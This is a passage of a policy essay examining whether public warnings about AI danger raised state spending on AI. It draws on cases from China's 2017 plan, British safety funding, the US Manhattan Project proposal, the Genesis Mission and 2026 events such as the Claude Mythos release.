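The two most recent US administrations provide a rough test. President Biden's administration took the warnings fairly seriously. In October 2023 he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. A year later he instructed the military and intelligence agencies to use AI more, as Landau-Taylor would predict, but that instruction was also meant to keep the United States ahead of its rivals.

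President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The administration was less receptive to warnings than its predecessor but more eager to build AI, and it then launched a national AI programme that it compared to the Manhattan Project.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

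In early 2026 the critics found a new example. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones that could attack without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, rejected these limits and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. On 27 February, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, he and Trump announced that they were designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

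*The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) quotes at length from an essay by Casey Mock, a writer on technology policy, who blamed the people who had been warning about AI. Mock writes that the movement that produced Anthropic had for years told officials that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. In his account, its members assumed that the people in power would respond sensibly, and made no allowance for impulsive officials or personal feuds. He compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched hamburger commercials all day and then passes the restaurant.

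In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and made them far richer than their products justified. He thinks the warnings also helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus also wants to prepare for dangerous AI, but he thinks people who exaggerated how soon it would arrive have made that harder.

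Neither writer quotes a document in which Hegseth or his staff mention the warnings. Marcus says only that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". The Pentagon also had a simpler reason to want the technology, since its own people had been using it.

The quarrel also does not show that state investment rose. It concerned the terms on which the military could use AI it was already buying, and it ended with one supplier replacing another. Officials who believed that Anthropic's AI would decide the country's fate would have had good reason to keep it. The episode is better evidence that alarm about a technology makes officials want control over it, though it is only suggestive.

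Mock and Marcus both assume that the forecasts of powerful AI were badly wrong. Their argument depends on this, because the less AI can do, the less its usefulness explains the Pentagon's interest and the more the warnings must. But the failures Marcus lists, such as miscounting letters and breaking the rules of chess, come from a draft he wrote in the summer of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. If it is now as useful as the Pentagon thinks, officials would want it even without the warnings.

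### The charge of hype

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a related accusation, that AI executives spread fear to raise money. They point out that an executive's motives can't show whether AI is dangerous.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also casts doubt on the idea that AI companies exaggerate the danger. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. According to the book, he left out that threat when he testified to Congress in 2023, and listed privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs among his concerns. If he had thought that fear of extinction would bring in public money, Congress would have been a good place to mention it. But a wish to avoid strict regulation would explain the omission equally well.

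This reply defends the truth of the warnings, but a true warning can still be counterproductive. Szilard's fears about the atomic bomb were well founded, yet his letter helped start the American programme. Answering Landau-Taylor requires looking at why governments spent money.

### Danger talk and race talk

Alarming messages about AI can be danger talk, which presents the technology itself as the threat, or race talk, which presents a rival's lead in it as the threat. One way to distinguish them is to imagine there is no rival, in which case the case for a pause would be stronger and the case for a crash programme would mostly disappear.

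In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encouraged cooperation. In their account, the harm comes from the message that somebody else might win, which leaves open whether warnings about the technology do similar harm.

Talk of an AI race was also common well before ChatGPT. In *Mainframes* (2020), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. These counts can't show what influenced governments.

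The same speaker often uses both messages. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" manufacturers exist. Although he means it as ridicule, the comparison fairly summarises AI companies' argument that the danger is a reason for the careful company to stay in the race. Tan's saviour premium follows the same logic.

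In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay for a government audience that treated AGI as a serious danger and concluded that the United States had to build it first. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI smarter than people. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes him as saying that AGI would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". If warnings about AI have turned into calls to race for it anywhere, this most likely happened among readers of essays like his.

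### Reasons that governments gave

The table shows how governments and their advisers justified five decisions or proposals on AI.

| Date | Decision or proposal | Main reasons given | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's national AI plan | Foreign competition, growth, public services and social control | Targets for the size of the industry |
| April 2023 | British taskforce on AI models | Growth, national capability, public trust | £100 million |
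| November 2023 | More computing for British AI research | Safety testing, science, leadership | Increase from £100 million to £300 million |
| November 2024 | US commission's call for an AGI programme | Competition with China | Multi-year funding requested from Congress |
| November 2025 | US Genesis Mission | A race for dominance, science, growth | No sum |

Fear of AI itself is a leading reason in only one row, the British computing decision of November 2023. A government that privately feared AI might still talk about growth because growth is more popular, so the dates help to check the stated reasons.

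### China after AlphaGo

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. The plan, in DigiChina's English translation (2017), calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and notes that the major developed countries were already adopting national strategies for it. The council wanted to build a first-mover advantage and hoped that AI would drive economic growth, improve medical care and education, and help the authorities to predict events and maintain social stability.

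The council discussed risks, including lost jobs, invasions of privacy and trouble in international relations, but treated them as problems to manage while "vigorously developing" the technology. By 2017 Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had been warning publicly about superintelligent AI for about three years, but nothing in the plan's opening assessment suggests that these warnings had made AI more attractive to the council.

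The council wanted China's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and one trillion by 2030, and it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These targets are large, but they don't measure state spending.

A popular explanation for the plan is the success of AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls the match against Ke a "Sputnik moment" for China. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Quartz, two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government said the defeats played a role in the plan.

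The match against Ke probably came too late to have caused the plan. The State Council completed it on 8 July, only six weeks after Ke's last game, and a document of that size would normally take longer to prepare. Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible cause, though China's AI policy was already taking shape by then. The *Internet+ Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a Chinese government document from May 2016 translated by CSET, carried out a 2015 policy and aimed at "new momentum for economic development". In October 2016 the Obama administration published its own AI research strategy, the kind of foreign plan the State Council said it was responding to.

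AlphaGo was a demonstration, not a warning. It affected Chinese officials somewhat as Hiroshima affected Stalin, by showing that the technology worked and that foreigners had it. If Landau-Taylor is right that people who feared AI helped DeepMind find its first funding, the warnings contributed a little to AlphaGo and so, indirectly, to the Chinese plan. But Google had owned DeepMind for two years before the match with Lee Sedol, so by then the early funding mattered very little.

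*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) concluded that Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders considered leadership in AI critical to future military and economic power. It also found much American commentary on China's AI efforts very inaccurate. Chinese leaders could consider AI critical to national power without believing that it might escape human control, and nothing in the 2017 plan suggests that they needed to hear about that risk to want the technology.

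### Britain's safety money

Britain is the most promising case for the claim that framing a technology as dangerous raises state spending on it, because its government publicly took up the warnings about AI and increased its AI spending in the same year.

However, the first money came too early to be a response to the open letter calling for a pause. In its budget of 15 March 2023, a week before the letter appeared, the UK government promised around £900 million for a very large supercomputer and a set of smaller ones called the AI Research Resource. That month it also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large systems behind products like ChatGPT. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a government press release of 24 April, announced the taskforce's funding. In it, ministers talked about productivity, public services and "sovereign" national capabilities. They presented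 safety mainly as a way to win the public's trust, so that people would use the technology.

By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. The government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, two months after he published an essay urging the world to slow the race to "God-like AI". According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce's job included leading "vital AI safety research". It still had the same £100 million. The warnings seem to have redirected money the government had already decided to spend.

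More money followed on 1 November, the first day of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* reports that funding for the AI Research Resource tripled from £100 million to £300 million. Most of the money was for the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The taskforce would have priority access to study risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to the government's press release the next day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, researchers at the new institute would also use the AI Research Resource.

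The warnings very probably affected the timing of this announcement and may have affected its size. But *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, from the British research funder UKRI, also traces the investment to an earlier review of the country's computing needs. Researchers would use the computers to work on new drugs and clean energy as well as AI safety.

The warnings added at most £200 million, or a fifth, to the roughly £1 billion the government had promised by April. That assumes they prompted the whole increase and none of it came from elsewhere in the computing budget. Some of the additional money paid for research into how AI goes wrong, which many of the people issuing warnings had asked for. The supercomputers are harder to classify, since they can be used both to test dangerous models and to help train them.

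The increase didn't protect British computing from budget pressures. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, including the largest supercomputer, saying there was no money for them. It revived the supercomputer the following year. More recent spending has had little to do with fear of AI. In the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, ministers promise shorter hospital waiting lists, help for start-ups and better cybersecurity.

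France promised €1.5 billion for AI in 2018, five years before the warnings that preceded the Bletchley summit, and presented the technology mainly as an opportunity. The British government would probably have found similar reasons to spend even if it had never heard of AI risk.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to proposing what Landau-Taylor predicted. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* urges Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would put the project's orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which they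 sent to Congress on 19 November 2024.

The commission exists to study China, which is the subject of its entire report. The introduction describes Chinese subsidies, military pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines, and an effort to dominate several industries, including AI. The recommendation contains no argument that AGI is dangerous in itself.

When Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners about the risk that humans might lose control of AGI, both answered by referring to competition with China. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the project, accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" but said he would rather the US government had this capability than the Chinese. Randall Schriver said he would be more worried if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

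This supports the backfire view less than it seems to. Kuiken treated the danger as a drawback of AGI, less serious than losing to China. He didn't say that it made AGI worth having. In terms of Norvia's game, he was aware of D but based his decision on L. Aschenbrenner's essay appeared five months before the report and may have helped persuade the commissioners that AGI was near. But the recommendation doesn't mention the essay, and Kuiken told Axios that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", which he could have learned from the companies' own announcements.

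Kuiken also urged his colleagues to assume that China might be further ahead than they knew, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to discover it. This seemed prudent after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. But the same kind of assumption led Americans to overestimate Soviet missile strength in the 1950s. Belfield gives the opposite advice, which is to find out whether the rival is racing before joining in.

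On 24 November 2025, a year after the commission's report, Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order never presents AI as a threat. Its security rules are meant to protect government data and research from outsiders.

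The Genesis Mission borrows the commission's comparison but not its aim of building AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, and to use AI on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order provides no money, because only Congress can do that, and much of what it describes already existed in separate laboratories. It is the only American document in the table that started a programme, but its author ignored the warnings, which makes it harder to attribute the programme to them.

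### From Mythos to the autumn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems first.

A company that refuses to sell its best product gives up revenue, so its warning is more credible than a speech. The warning also reveals more than a speech, because a foreign government could conclude from it that AI had become a serious hacking tool and that an American company had it. If public warnings ever raise state investment by showing that a technology works, this one should have.

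The clearest official responses were about restriction and access. Concern about cybersecurity led Washington to suspend the related Fable 5 model in June and the European Commission to call for sovereign AI in July. The Commission's plan gives some support to the backfire view, since Europeans wanted frontier AI partly because they had learned of the threat it posed to their computers. But they had also just learned that Washington could cut off access to it, and they had not yet committed new money.

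The Mythos warning gives governments a reason to acquire AI, because a country that fears AI-assisted hackers can use the same AI to find the flaws in its software before they do. Building more AI offers no such protection against losing control of it, which is the fear behind warnings about extinction. Critics who blame "doomers" for state investment usually mean warnings about extinction, but warnings about hacking give a ministry a much better reason to ask for money.

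Warnings about AI became more prominent over the summer. In June, Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause in AI development, which Dispatches dismissed as a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. The news spread so widely that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why so many earlier warnings had not.

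Trump refused to slow AI down. But at the end of September he and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In a separate appeal, 21 countries called for mandatory testing.

None of these responses was a spending programme. Landau-Taylor could reply that the warnings had not yet convinced the US government, that it will start to build once they do, and that a large programme takes more than a few months to appear in a budget. Still, in the months when the warnings were loudest, the government left AI research to the companies and asked them to be careful, rather than announcing that it was taking over the research for the military. This approach disappointed people who wanted a halt, but it was also not what Landau-Taylor had predicted.

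### Agreement without alarm

Another argument for public warnings is that rivals can't agree to limit a danger neither believes in. Abraham and colleagues call for common knowledge of the risks, which private letters can't easily create. When Churchill rejected Bohr's secret advice about a nuclear arms race, nobody outside a small circle could press the case. In contrast, public fear of fallout gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason their voters or allies could understand for signing the test ban.

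On this view, a warning may be worth giving even if it leads to some extra investment. Suppose it raises two governments' spending on AI by a tenth, but also raises the chance of an enforceable agreement between them from 5% to 20%. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race would probably end in disaster should still want the warning. Someone like Marcus, who doesn't think the worst kind of AI is near, would see much less benefit in the agreement and could reasonably object to the extra spending.

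Landau-Taylor's essay hardly considers this trade. He mentions that some of the people he criticises favour a treaty with China, but he mainly attacks domestic regulation, which would leave other countries free to continue. His argument is stronger against that policy, because a government that restrained only its own companies would soon hear that China was catching up.

The dialogue between Washington and Beijing on AI is modest evidence that warnings can lead to diplomacy as well as state investment. It came after months of warnings, and the two governments would have had less to discuss if both had thought AI harmless. But they had other reasons to talk, including trade and avoiding military accidents, and neither has accepted a limit on what it builds. The Baruch Plan also got a serious hearing because people feared atomic weapons, but the negotiations failed, and the United States and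 the Soviet Union both made them.
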